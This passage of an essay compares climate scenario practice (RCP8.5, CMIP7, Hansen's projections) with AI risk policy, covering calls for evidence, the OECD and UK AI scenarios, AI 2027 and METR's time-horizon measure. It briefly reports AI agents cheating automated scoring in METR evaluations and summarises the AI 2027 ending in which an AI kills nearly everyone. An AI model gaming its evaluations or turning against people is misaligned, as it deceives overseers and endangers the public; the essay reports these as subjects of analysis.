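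Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They quote the physicist Fred Singer, who wrote in 1990 that the science of global warming was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The comparison does less to discredit calls for more evidence than it seems to, because people can misuse a reasonable demand. Singer's description of the uncertainty was partly fair, since the IPCC had not yet claimed to detect a human influence on the climate. But he did not account for the harm that delay would cause while carbon dioxide accumulated.

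Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning certain kinds of deployment. Process regulation limits how they do it, for example by requiring them to register large models or report serious incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, including outside risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and documented procedures for shutting a system down.

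The worked example supports this. If, as before, a late response could avoid 90 percent of the loss but has only an even chance of coming in time, waiting has an expected cost of $5.75 billion, compared with $5 billion for acting now. A reporting rule that costs $0.5 billion and raises the chance of a timely warning to 90 percent would reduce the expected cost of waiting to $2.85 billion, including the cost of the rule, making it cheaper than acting now.

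Casper and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that their measures would burden developers. They reply that the largest companies have already promised to take the most demanding ones. This is less reassuring for a smaller company that has made no such promise, and an outside assessment costs more than filling in a registration form. The second objection is that the measures would lead to stricter rules. They reply that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should not need protection from information. That is a good answer as long as officials read the reports with an open mind.

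The 2025 California report, which Newsom had requested after the veto, moved closer to this view. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that evidence includes predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as well as observed harm. They argued that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without watching one explode. The case for relying on prediction is weaker for AI, because physicists understand nuclear chain reactions far better than anyone understands how a model acquires a dangerous skill. The report itself describes the scientific foundations of modern AI as immature. It therefore mainly recommended ways to produce evidence, such as more transparency, outside evaluation and the reporting of harmful incidents. It also advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk. That test can mislead if each new model is compared only with the one before it, since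 each may add only a little danger while the total grows large.

The remaining disagreement is about costly rules that are hard to reverse, for which the climate treaty offers a precedent. The 1992 convention was close to process regulation, and binding targets came only after the IPCC had found evidence of human influence on the climate. That sequence was sensible, but the warming that UNEP still projects shows how a process can replace action.

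### Unreliable probabilities and resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that anyone can supply the probability that the argument needs. In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, which Casper and colleagues quote, they call it meaningless to estimate the risk from artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that matches people at almost every mental task, because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". A car insurer can count past accidents, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion, but nobody has comparable data or theory for an AI catastrophe. They therefore reject the precautionary principle and want policymakers not to commit themselves based on speculative estimates. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains the wider view behind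 this position, that AI is a transformative technology like electricity or the internet.

Critics are right that a precise figure such as 10 percent would give false confidence. But a government that does nothing because it has no reliable probability has in effect treated the danger as too unlikely to justify a rule. The criticism is strongest against expensive, permanent restrictions, which are justified only if the probability estimate is roughly right. A cheap reporting requirement can be worthwhile across a wide range of probabilities.

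In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues proposed relying on a broad set of defences centred on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They consider resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They accept that slowing change can gain time, but they object to preserving existing arrangements as a goal in itself. They also plan to test regularly whether AI agents can carry out open-ended research. The tests could give early warning that AI was speeding up its own development. In the first round, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

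In the worked example, resilience raises the share of the loss that a late response can avoid. If that share rose from 20 to 60 percent, the expected cost of waiting would fall from $8.5 billion to $4.5 billion, slightly below the cost of acting now. The benefits of resilience also depend less on a correct forecast. A hospital that keeps its software up to date is safer from human hackers even if the predicted wave of AI cyberattacks never comes. But preparation takes time and money, and it helps least against harms that spread faster than people can respond. A health service may need months to produce and distribute a vaccine against an engineered virus, and many people could die before it was ready. The case for acting early against such harms remains strong even if they are unlikely.

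## Scenarios, and what happens when a worst case is read as a forecast

Climate models need emissions figures to run, but nobody can calculate how much coal the world will burn in 2080, because that depends on future inventions and elections. Researchers therefore use scenarios, which research groups agree on in advance and share. One high-emission scenario, RCP8.5, became the best-known picture of the future climate. Many people took it for a forecast, which its makers had not intended, and by 2026 opponents of climate policy were citing it as proof that climate science had failed.

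### How a shared set works

Herman Kahn, a military strategist at the RAND Corporation, brought the word "scenario" into planning in the 1960s. Climate researchers adopted the idea because a full climate model uses so much computing time that each group can run only a handful of futures.

An integrated assessment model turns a team's assumptions about society into yearly emissions. The emissions determine the radiative forcing, the change in the balance between the energy reaching the Earth and the energy leaving it, measured in watts per square metre. Climate models take these figures as inputs, and researchers who study impacts use the models' results.

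Shared scenarios supply the common inputs that CMIP needs to compare climate models. They also let researchers in other fields, such as crop science and sea-level research, combine their findings without having worked together, because their studies assume the same future.

A shared set of scenarios also keeps arguments about policy separate from arguments about physics. The atmosphere responds to how much gas people emit, whatever their reasons. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), who designed the newest set in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, call the social storylines behind their emissions illustrative because many different societies could produce the same total. A government can therefore reject a storyline about economic growth without disputing the physics. Physicists can also revise their estimates of climate sensitivity without taking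 a position on carbon taxes.

Separating economic modelling from impact research makes the scenarios less realistic. Van Vuuren and colleagues asked economic modellers to leave out the damage that warming would do to farms, energy use and growth, because impact researchers add it later and would otherwise count it twice. In the hottest scenarios, people therefore go on producing and burning fuel as if the heat did no harm, and the designers accept that these futures are plausible only on that assumption.

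### The dispute over probabilities

The IPCC's 1990 report used one "business as usual" scenario and three in which governments adopted climate policies. Business as usual meant the future to expect if nobody made a special effort to change it, like the baseline in a cost-benefit analysis. By the late 1990s these scenarios were out of date, and the researchers writing new ones disagreed about whether to say how likely each was.

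The climate scientist Stephen Schneider argued that the scenarios should come with probabilities, because policy analysts would otherwise have to "work out the implicit probability assignments for themselves". Others involved thought that nobody could assess likelihoods a century ahead, and that any numbers would mislead people about how foreseeable the future was. Their view prevailed, and the IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000) gave no likelihoods and marked no scenario as the baseline. It emphasised four scenarios, an even number, so that nobody could pick the middle one as the best guess, and it called a single best guess "neither desirable nor possible". Pielke and Ritchie (2021), who tell this history in *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality*, think both sides had good arguments.

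A formula makes clear what was missing. The chance that warming will exceed 4°C is:

P(above 4°C) = Σ P(above 4°C given scenario s) × P(s)

The sum runs over all possible scenarios. Climate models supply the first term on the right, but the 2000 report deliberately omits P(s), which can greatly change the result. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) estimates that warming has about a 25 percent chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150 if current policies continue, and about a 60 percent chance if governments abandon them. If these were the only two possible futures, and the second had a probability of 10 percent, the overall chance would be 28.5 percent. If the two were equally likely, it would be 42.5 percent. A port authority that receives both scenarios without probabilities still has to weight them, perhaps without noticing, which was Schneider's point.

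But the scenario authors were right that experts would not agree on P(s). In 2019, Hausfather reported in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario* that a forthcoming survey of energy experts gave RCP8.5 a 5 percent chance among futures without climate policy. A study co-authored by the economist William Nordhaus gave a 35 percent chance that the world would exceed it by 2100. The two questions were not identical, but the gap is too wide for that difference to explain much of it. P(s) also depends partly on what the report's readers do. A parliament deciding whether to close its coal-fired power stations cannot treat its own vote as an event outside its control.

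Scenarios have many uses even without probabilities. A water company can check whether a planned reservoir would cope in every scenario, and a finance ministry can compare how a policy performs in each. But neither can calculate from these scenarios alone whether acting now is cheaper than waiting, because that requires at least a rough probability of harm.

Environmental groups also objected to some of the new scenarios, in which emissions fell modestly without any climate policy, because they worried that this would weaken the case for having one. Pielke and Ritchie cite a 2012 review by the Dutch scenario researcher Detlef van Vuuren and others for this account. The objection shows that people were already using scenarios to motivate action as well as to explore the future.

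### The concentration pathways

After the IPCC's 2007 report, climate modellers wanted new scenarios by 2010, in time for the report due in 2013. Writing full social storylines first would have taken too long, so researchers started with four levels of radiative forcing for the year 2100. They chose a published scenario to represent each level and gave the scenarios to the climate modellers immediately. Meanwhile, economists would work out which kinds of society could lead to each level.

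The resulting Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs) were named for their forcing levels of 2.6, 4.5, 6.0 and 8.5 watts per square metre. People often mistake these numbers for degrees of warming. The wide spacing helped researchers because the effects of strong forcing are easier to distinguish from natural variability than those of weak forcing.

The four pathways came from four different economic models with different assumptions, and only the model run behind RCP8.5 had no climate policy in it. The difference between the damage under RCP8.5 and the damage under RCP4.5 does not measure the benefit of climate policy alone, because the two scenarios also differed in population, income and technology. For this reason, Richard Moss and colleagues, who described the new process in *Nature* in 2010, warned that RCP8.5 could not serve as the no-policy reference for the other pathways.

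The economists' half of the work, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), appeared in 2017, about five years late. The five storylines describe sustainability, a middle road, regional rivalry, inequality and fossil-fuelled development. Researchers can combine a storyline with a forcing level, so SSP2-4.5 is the middle road with enough climate policy to limit forcing to 4.5 watts per square metre. This made it possible to compare policies properly, because researchers could now keep the society the same and change only the policy.

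The new storylines also showed how unusual 8.5 watts was. Without climate policy, the middle road led to about 6.5, and only fossil-fuelled development reached 8.5. That scenario, SSP5-8.5, had a fast-growing economy and a population that peaked around 2050, whereas its predecessor, RCP8.5, had a large population with slowly rising incomes.

### Coal in RCP8.5

*RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) combines high population growth, slow income growth and modest technological progress with no climate policy. In this scenario, most of the growth in energy supply comes from coal. Coal use rises about fivefold by 2100, or more than sixfold by some counts, and factories turn coal into liquid fuel for vehicles once oil runs short.

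This seemed less strange at the time because global carbon dioxide emissions had risen by 30 percent in a decade, coal use had risen by nearly 50 percent, and solar power and batteries were still expensive. Even so, the scenario's designers meant it to be extreme. About 90 percent of the published scenarios without climate policy had lower forcing.

Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi, energy researchers at the University of British Columbia, traced the coal in these scenarios to an error in how modellers estimated supply. Many models started from the total amount of coal in the ground and assumed that companies would learn to extract it cheaply, which made enormous quantities available at little extra cost. But in an earlier paper, *The 1,000 GtC Coal Question*, they had noted that over two decades hard-coal prices doubled while better surveys cut estimates of the world's reserves by two-thirds.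 In *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal* (2017), they concluded that RCP8.5 and similar scenarios were "exceptionally unlikely" and should not be a benchmark for policy studies.

Reserves are an imperfect limit because they include only known deposits that companies can extract at current prices and with current technology, so they can grow if prices rise or equipment improves. Van Vuuren and colleagues point out that their new high scenario involves burning far more fossil fuel than today's reserves contain, though less than the estimated total resource. The case against RCP8.5 is therefore strongest when it combines geology with economics, because a society would have to choose expensive coal over cheaper alternatives for decades.

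Pielke and Ritchie add that the error extended well beyond the worst case. Even in the sustainability storyline without climate policy, coal use did not fall below its current level until after 2080. Scenarios that met climate targets then needed huge amounts of technology to remove carbon dioxide from the air, partly to cancel emissions from coal that nobody was likely to burn. So an unrealistic baseline can also distort estimates of what a policy must do and how much it will cost.

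### How a high scenario became "business as usual"

Keywan Riahi and colleagues described RCP8.5 as a "high-emission business as usual scenario". They meant it was at the high end of the many possible futures without climate policy. Other researchers kept "business as usual" but dropped "high-emission". Riahi later told Hausfather he wished he had been clearer.

The design of the scenario set encouraged the mistake. Only one pathway, RCP8.5, came from a model run without climate policy, so researchers who wanted to compare worlds with and without policy had no other baseline. Hundreds of papers after the 2013 IPCC report treated RCP8.5 as business as usual. The scenarios' builders and users worked in different fields, and Hausfather describes the result as a breakdown in communication between them. Pielke and Ritchie blame the IPCC more directly, saying it applied the "business as usual"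 label itself. They call the continuing misuse one of the most significant failures of scientific integrity this century.

Their search of Google Scholar found almost 7,200 papers that used RCP8.5 between the start of 2020 and mid-June 2021. That figure measures how common the scenario was, not how often researchers misused it. Researchers have good reason to choose a high scenario when they test how ice sheets respond to extreme warming, but not when they tell a city what to expect in 2080, unless they say plainly that it is a worst case.

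Under RCP8.5, the IPCC projected about 4.3°C of warming by the last two decades of this century. An engineer designing a flood barrier for a nuclear power station might reasonably plan for that much warming, because a failure would be so serious. But a council that treats the same figure as the expected outcome may spend money on a flood barrier when spending it on hospital cooling would save more lives.

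In a 2020 *Nature* article, Hausfather and Glen Peters, a researcher at the Norwegian climate institute CICERO, asked their colleagues to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. As they recall with Piers Forster in *On the death of RCP8.5*, they argued that the scenario became less plausible each year as clean energy grew cheaper and coal use levelled off. They also argued that climate action was justified without the threat of 5°C of warming.

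Some researchers defended RCP8.5. One of their better arguments was that warming can release extra carbon from soils and thawing ground, so a world with somewhat lower emissions could end up hotter than its emissions alone would suggest. When modellers fed in the scenario's emissions and let the carbon cycle respond, the forcing came out at about 8.75 watts per square metre instead of 8.5. But this effect is small next to the gap between the scenario's emissions and actual emissions, which have stayed closer to RCP4.5 over the past decade.

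### The seven scenarios of 2026

Work on a replacement set of scenarios began at a meeting in Reading, England, in June 2023. Van Vuuren and colleagues presented early ideas in two webinars that September, sent a draft to an advisory group of about 80 people at the end of the year, and opened a second draft to scientists and other users in May 2024. The journal then held its own public review. The final design, which is part of the seventh phase of CMIP, appeared on 7 April 2026, and the underlying data became available for general use on 1 September.

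The set has seven scenarios, each named for its emissions path. Hausfather ran them all through a simple climate model to estimate the warming, because the full models had not finished running. The ranges in brackets contain 90 percent of his results.

| Scenario | Emissions path | CO₂, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | As high as plausible, with climate policies rolled back | 3,820 | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
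| High-to-Low | High until mid-century, then net zero CO₂ by 2100 | 2,566 | 2.8°C (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | Policies frozen as they stood in 2025 | 2,814 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-Low | Medium until 2040, then net zero CO₂ by 2100 | 1,757 | 2.3°C (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | Likely to keep warming below 2°C | 673 | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) |
| Low-to-Negative | Overshoots 1.5°C, then removes more than it emits | 384 | 1.7°C (1.2–2.5) |
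| Very Low | Back to about 1.5°C with as little overshoot as plausible | 310 | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |

The new scenarios' central estimates of warming in 2100 range from 1.6°C to 3.3°C, compared with 1.5°C to 4.7°C for the previous set in the same simple model. The top scenarios in the three earlier generations all produced between 4.6°C and 4.9°C, so the highest estimate had barely changed in more than two decades before it fell.

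Van Vuuren and colleagues included only plausible scenarios, which they define as those with a "non-negligible likelihood of occurring". They wrote that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible" because of cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emission trends. At the low end, they considered how fast countries could realistically cut emissions or expand carbon removal. The world had not begun the steep cuts that the older low scenarios assumed for the 2020s, so they also excluded a path that never exceeds 1.5°C.

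The designers call plausibility a subjective judgement and warn that the real future may fall outside their range. They gave no probabilities because the methods for estimating them rest on choices that researchers do not widely share. Yet their plausibility test already relies on probability, since it excludes futures with a negligible chance. They also expect the High and Very Low scenarios to be less likely than those in between. This is a sensible compromise between Schneider and his opponents because it warns users about the extremes without claiming unavailable precision.

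The new paper also rejects the old label, stating that High is "not a 'business-as-usual' scenario", and adds that Medium is not the most likely one. The set has no scenario without climate policy, the role RCP8.5 had filled, so a government that wants to know what its existing policies have achieved will need to find a baseline elsewhere.

### The executive order and the president's post

By then, politicians were criticizing the mistake too. In May 2025 a White House executive order on scientific standards accused the previous administration of using science misleadingly and gave RCP8.5 as one example. It called the scenario a worst case based on highly unlikely assumptions about coal, and said that scientists had warned against presenting it as likely. This was a fair description of the scientific criticism. But the order faulted agencies for using RCP8.5 to study the effects of a "higher"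 warming scenario, which was the scenario's purpose.

On 16 May 2026, some weeks after the new design appeared, President Trump posted that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted that its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" In *Factcheck*, McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) found that the IPCC had made no such admission. Scientists working under the World Climate Research Programme had designed the scenarios. The IPCC assesses scenarios but does not produce or own them, and the designers treated its comments like those of any other reviewer. Scientists writing on the blog RealClimate (2026) pointed out that each new phase of the project would naturally update its scenarios.

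A projection from RCP8.5 would be wrong if the world followed that emissions path and the warming did not come. The president's post ignored the condition that the world follow the path, and so had everyone who called the scenario business as usual. That label turned the projection into a forecast, and the forecast failed. A reader who had spent years seeing 4°C or 5°C described as the normal outcome could reasonably conclude that somebody had changed the story.

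### How much of the fall was progress?

Hausfather and the political scientist Pielke, who also criticised the linear model of science and policy, both welcomed the retirement of RCP8.5 but disagree about what it means.

Hausfather and colleagues regard most of the 1.7°C gap between RCP8.5 and the new Medium scenario as a correction, because RCP8.5 was never the expected future. They think a fairer baseline is the average of the published scenarios without climate policy, which is about 3.5°C of warming by 2100. The Medium scenario leads to about 2.8°C in their version, so policy and technology have reduced expected warming by about 0.7°C, or roughly 40 percent of the gap. Two outside estimates from before the Paris Agreement support their baseline. The International Energy Agency (IEA) put it at 3.5°C, and the research group Climate Action Tracker put it at 3.6°C.

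The weak point is the 3.5°C, because nobody can observe the world without climate policy and the average depends on which scenarios modellers chose to publish. If all the baselines assumed too much coal, as Pielke and Ritchie argue, then 3.5°C was also too high and the real progress is smaller than 0.7°C. Hausfather and colleagues note a bias in the other direction, since some of those baselines already included the cheaper clean energy of the 2010s.

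They also disagree about what counts as progress. If solar panels would have become cheap anyway, little of the reduction is due to policy. Hausfather and colleagues reply that governments helped make them cheap through American research funding, subsidies in Germany and Japan, and later Chinese investment. This is convincing for solar power, but it does not apply to the downgrade of coal reserves, which corrected bad data.

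Pielke thinks the new set is still too high. In *Plausible Scenarios Still Indicate 2°C to 3°C* (2026), he took 1,318 scenarios from the IPCC's database and calculated how fast emissions grew in each between 2005 and 2050. He kept those whose growth rate was within 0.1 or 0.3 percentage points a year of a benchmark, which combined actual emissions up to 2025 with an IEA projection from then to 2050. Their median warming in 2100 was 2.1°C, well below that of the Medium scenario.

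His method is useful because it checks scenarios against observed data. But 25 of the 45 years in the benchmark are still in the future, and the result depends on which IEA projection fills them. The median is 2.1°C with the agency's Stated Policies projection and 2.7°C with its Current Policies projection, in which emissions stay near today's level. Many scenarios in the database were also designed to explore ambitious climate policy, so the median of those that pass the filter is not the most probable temperature.

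In *The Retreat Continues* (2026), Pielke noted that the final High scenario had about a fifth less fossil carbon dioxide than the illustrative version in the April data. He wants scientists to reconsider tens of thousands of studies that used the retired scenarios. Many can be salvaged, though. A study of how maize responds to 4°C of warming still applies to a world that much warmer, and only its date for reaching 4°C is now doubtful.

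### A new argument about 2150

In September 2026 Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells wrote in the *New York Times* that current policies gave the world about a 25 percent chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150. They described the new results as "forecasts". Pielke objected in *Fool Us Once* (2026) that the economic models behind the scenarios stop in 2100. The designers extended emissions beyond that date with simple rules so that scientists could study slow processes such as melting ice sheets. They never claimed that the extensions were the plausible result of today's policies.

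Pielke is right about the word. The 25 percent is the chance of exceeding 4°C given the extended Medium scenario, the first term in the formula above, and nobody has estimated the probability of the extension itself. Hausfather had written three weeks earlier that people should not treat Medium as a forecast. His underlying point still holds, because warming continues for as long as net carbon dioxide emissions stay above zero. *New Global Climate Scenarios*, from PBL, the Dutch government institute where van Vuuren works, also projects that by about 2150 the High scenario will reach the temperature once projected for 2100. But Hausfather spent years correcting the misuse of RCP8.5 and still slipped from projection to forecast in a newspaper article, so a warning in a technical paper will not prevent the same mistake.

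### Scenario sets for AI

Governments have also begun to use scenarios for AI. In February 2026 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, published four scenarios for AI up to 2030. Progress stalls in the first, slows in the second and continues at its recent pace in the third. In the fourth, it accelerates until AI systems match or exceed people at most mental tasks. The OECD based the scenarios on published evidence and expert advice about what drives progress.

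The UK's Government Office for Science took a different approach in its five scenarios, also for 2030, first published in 2023. Its staff worked with outside experts to identify five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people adopt it, and how countries get along. They combined these into scenarios such as "AI 'Wild West'" and "AI Disappoints".

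The OECD's set resembles the concentration pathways, because it varies a quantity in the middle of the causal chain and leaves open what society does with it. The British set is closer to the socioeconomic storylines. Ideally, a researcher could combine the two and ask what rapid progress would do in a world where a few companies control AI and in one where anyone can download it. This is difficult at present because both sets are mostly verbal descriptions, such as "progress slows", which an economist cannot put into a model the way a climate modeller can put in tonnes of carbon dioxide.

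Neither set gives likelihoods, for the familiar reasons that experts disagree and the outcome depends partly on what companies and governments decide. But the argument made in 2000, that nobody can assess likelihoods a century ahead, is much weaker for scenarios that end in 2030.

### *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project, a small nongovernmental research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published the best-known AI scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company almost month by month. The company automates programming early in 2027, uses AI to speed up its own research and has a superintelligent system by the end of the year. Readers can then choose between two endings. In one, the company slows down and keeps control. In the other, it races against China and the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In a May 2025 interview,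 US Vice President JD Vance mentioned reading the scenario.

Many people read the title as a prediction. They had more reason to do so than readers of RCP8.5 did, because Kokotajlo and his co-authors considered 2027 the most likely single year when they published. Their median dates, by which they thought the event as likely as not to have happened, were somewhat later. The gap between the most likely date and the median can be large, because estimates of when a technology will arrive usually have a long tail. It might take decades, but it cannot arrive before today. For example, if a forecast follows a lognormal distribution (a common, lopsided bell curve) with σ = 0.8 and a median five years away, the most likely date is only 2.6 years away, and the chance that the technology arrives by then is just 21 percent.

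A detailed story is also less likely than it feels. If a plot needs ten developments in a row, and each has an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the whole plot has about an 11 percent chance. The details can still raise useful questions, even if the date is wrong. For example, a regulator who reads that a company keeps its strongest model secret for months can ask whether the law would require the company to tell anyone.

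The group's forecast of when AI would automate programming depended heavily on an assumption, much like the flat supply curve. One version of the model assumed that each doubling in the length of tasks AI could complete would take 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the next takes 4.5, then 4.05, and all future doublings together take 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50 months. The model therefore reaches tasks of unlimited length in just over four years, however short the tasks are at the start. Critics objected that past data could not establish such a curve. The group had treated it as one possibility among several, but few readers of the story would have known that.

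In November 2025 Kokotajlo put his own median at around 2030, and at the end of the year the group released a new model with later dates for automated programming. *The Guardian* reported this as an expert delaying the timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. In the spring of 2026 the group moved its dates earlier again. These are ordinary revisions for a forecaster who follows the evidence, but because the title contained a year, every change looked like a retreat or a vindication. The new climate scenarios avoid this problem because they are named for their emissions.

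### What a common AI set would need

A shared set of AI scenarios would have to start with numbers that different researchers could use, such as training compute, spending on data centres, improvements in methods and the delay before a model's weights become public. All of these can be measured at least roughly. It is harder to find a counterpart to radiative forcing, a single quantity that combines many causes and predicts their effects. The length of task that AI can complete might serve for software work, but it is a poor guide to capability in biology or persuasion. Several measures would probably represent AI capability more accurately than one.

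The set of AI scenarios should include one in which policy does not change, and it should combine the same technical path with different rules. Otherwise analysts will repeat the mistake of comparing RCP8.5 with RCP4.5, and credit a safety law with differences caused by slower chips. Several teams should model each scenario independently, as the economic modellers did for the climate set, so that one team's hidden assumption does not end up in all of them.

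A set of scenarios should include a high one, because regulators need to know whether their plans would still work if progress were very rapid. Its name or first line should identify it as a high case, and the text should say roughly how likely it is. If the writers cannot agree on a probability, they can publish each group's estimate separately. Even from a range of 5 to 35 percent, a regulator could see that the scenario is a real possibility but not the expected future.

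The set of AI scenarios would also have to change much faster than the climate set. The SSP scenarios used data up to 2015, and several of the years they projected had already passed when the IPCC published its results in 2021. A six-year delay would make an AI scenario useless. Annual updates would work better, with old versions kept for comparison, though research that takes two years would always lag behind the latest version.

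Finally, someone has to choose who writes the scenarios. Pielke complains in *The World's Most Important Science Advisory Committee* that 16 of the 29 people who created the CMIP7 scenario data work at just two institutes, in Austria and Germany, while Africa has two participating institutions and China one. Open reviews did give the public a chance to comment, contrary to his claim, but he could find no published rules for selecting members or declaring conflicts of interest. Such rules would matter even more for AI, because the people who know most about future training runs work for the companies that plan them. A company that expects strict regulation under the high scenario has a reason to call that scenario implausible.

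## How well projections have matched events

A legislature that restricts coal because of a projection should check how accurate earlier projections were. Comparing projected temperatures with measured ones can be a misleading test of a climate model. Even a good model will project too much warming if the world emits less than the modeller assumed. Two mistakes in a bad model can also cancel, so that it projects the right temperature.

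### Testing an old projection fairly

Modellers often run a hindcast, a simulation of the past, and compare it with measurements. A good match may be weak evidence that the model is accurate, because they may have adjusted it to fit those same measurements. Comparing an old published projection with what happened afterwards is a stricter test, because a modeller in 1975 could not have tuned a model to the temperatures of 2010.

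Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, ran two checks on 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. The first compared projected and observed warming over time. The second compared the amount of warming per unit of radiative forcing, which removes most of the error in the assumed emissions:

implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

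Dividing warming by the extra forcing that caused it, then multiplying by the roughly 3.7 watts per square metre that a doubling of carbon dioxide adds, gives the implied warming per doubling before the oceans have fully warmed in response. Suppose a model projected 0.9°C of warming from 1.5 watts of extra forcing, and the world then warmed by 0.6°C from 1 watt. The projected warming was 50 percent too high, but the implied response is 2.2°C in both cases, so the error came from the projected emissions rather than the model's treatment of the climate.

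Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observations on the first check, and 14 were on the second. A projection counted as consistent if the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between it and the observations included zero. Of the seven that failed the first check, four had projected too much warming and three too little.

Some early models passed the first check partly by luck. Several from the 1970s ignored the time oceans take to absorb heat, so they warmed too readily. They also included only carbon dioxide as an influence on the climate, so their forcing was too low, and the two errors offset each other. One projection from 1970 passed on temperature but failed once the researchers accounted for forcing.

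The score of 14 out of 17 slightly overstates the models' accuracy. A projection passes more easily when the margins of error are wide, and the second check widens them by adding uncertainty about past forcing. Five of the 17 projections came from two papers, and all 17 concerned the global average temperature, which is easier to project than rainfall in one country. But the 1970s results are impressive because many scientists then thought the world had been cooling for decades. The models used physics to project roughly the right rate of warming before temperature measurements could confirm it, and rules based on future harm depend on projections of this kind.

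### Hansen's 1988 projection

James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, and his colleagues published three projections in 1988, the year he testified to the US Senate about global warming. Scenario A assumed fast-growing emissions, and Hansen expected it to end up "on the high side of reality". He thought Scenario B was perhaps the most plausible. Scenario C assumed drastic cuts in emissions.

Hausfather and colleagues gave each projection a skill score on both checks. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the projection did no better than assuming no change.

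| Scenario | Growth in forcing compared with reality | Skill on warming over time | Skill on warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% faster | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| B | 27% faster | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| C | Roughly flat after 2000 | 0.66 | 0.28 |

Hansen's Scenario B projected about 54 percent more warming than the world experienced up to 2017. Its forcing grew 27 percent too fast, mainly because Hansen overestimated methane and halocarbons (industrial gases such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators). Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model also warmed about 21 percent too much for a given forcing. That excess is within the uncertainty, so B passes the second check. But the model was probably somewhat too sensitive, since its climate sensitivity of 4.2°C was near the top of the range the IPCC gave in 1990.

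Governments had agreed in 1987 to limit CFCs because these gases destroy the ozone layer, and they later tightened the limits. The success of these limits therefore caused part of Hansen's error.

Scenario C matched measured temperatures best, although the drastic cuts it assumed never happened. The second check, which divides warming by forcing, works only if a scenario's assumed path roughly resembles what happened. In Scenario C, forcing barely changed after 2000 but warming from earlier emissions continued, so the check gives a response that is too high.

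### The models that ran too hot

Climate scientists rarely rely on one model. If each model errs in its own way, the errors partly cancel in the average. Models that share a mistake do not gain this benefit. For n equally good models, where ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two, the number of independent models they are worth is:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Thirty models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as two independent models. Climate models share code, and their developers read the same papers about clouds.

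In the sixth phase of CMIP, whose results began to appear around 2019, the models' climate sensitivity ranged from 1.8°C to 5.6°C, compared with 2.1°C to 4.7°C in the previous phase. Clouds were the main reason the range changed. In several new models, warming thinned or removed more of the low cloud that reflects sunlight, especially over the Southern Ocean. Some of these models represented cloud droplets more realistically than earlier models did, so improving one part of a model did not guarantee a better projection.

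Researchers had good reasons to doubt the models that projected the most warming. Many of these models simulated more warming in recent decades than thermometers had measured, and one leading American model simulated a much colder last ice age than geological evidence supports.

Earlier IPCC reports had mostly weighted models equally. For its 2021 report, the panel estimated climate sensitivity from the physics of individual processes, the warming since the nineteenth century and evidence of ancient climates. It concluded that sensitivity was likely between 2.5°C and 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C. It then used this estimate and the observed warming to narrow the range of the models' projections, which reduced the influence of the models that projected the most warming.

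This was the right decision, but it gave the assessors more discretion than a plain average would have, and a sceptic could suspect them of discarding inconvenient results. Their best defence is that they used several kinds of evidence independent of the models' future projections, and that the numbers they discarded were the more alarming ones. Many researchers kept averaging all the models, and in 2022 Hausfather and four other climate scientists warned in *Nature* that this exaggerated the warming.

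### How METR measures time horizons

AI policy's closest equivalent to a temperature record comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's main measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

METR first pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of each task. An AI agent then attempts each task about six times, and a program scores the results. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring program. METR then fits a curve to the agent's results:

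log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(task length)

Here p is the chance of success, α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50 percent, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2 to the power α/β. The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and an AI agent usually finishes them several times faster than a person would.

A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of success on two-hour tasks on average, but its chances vary from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

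### Extrapolating the trend

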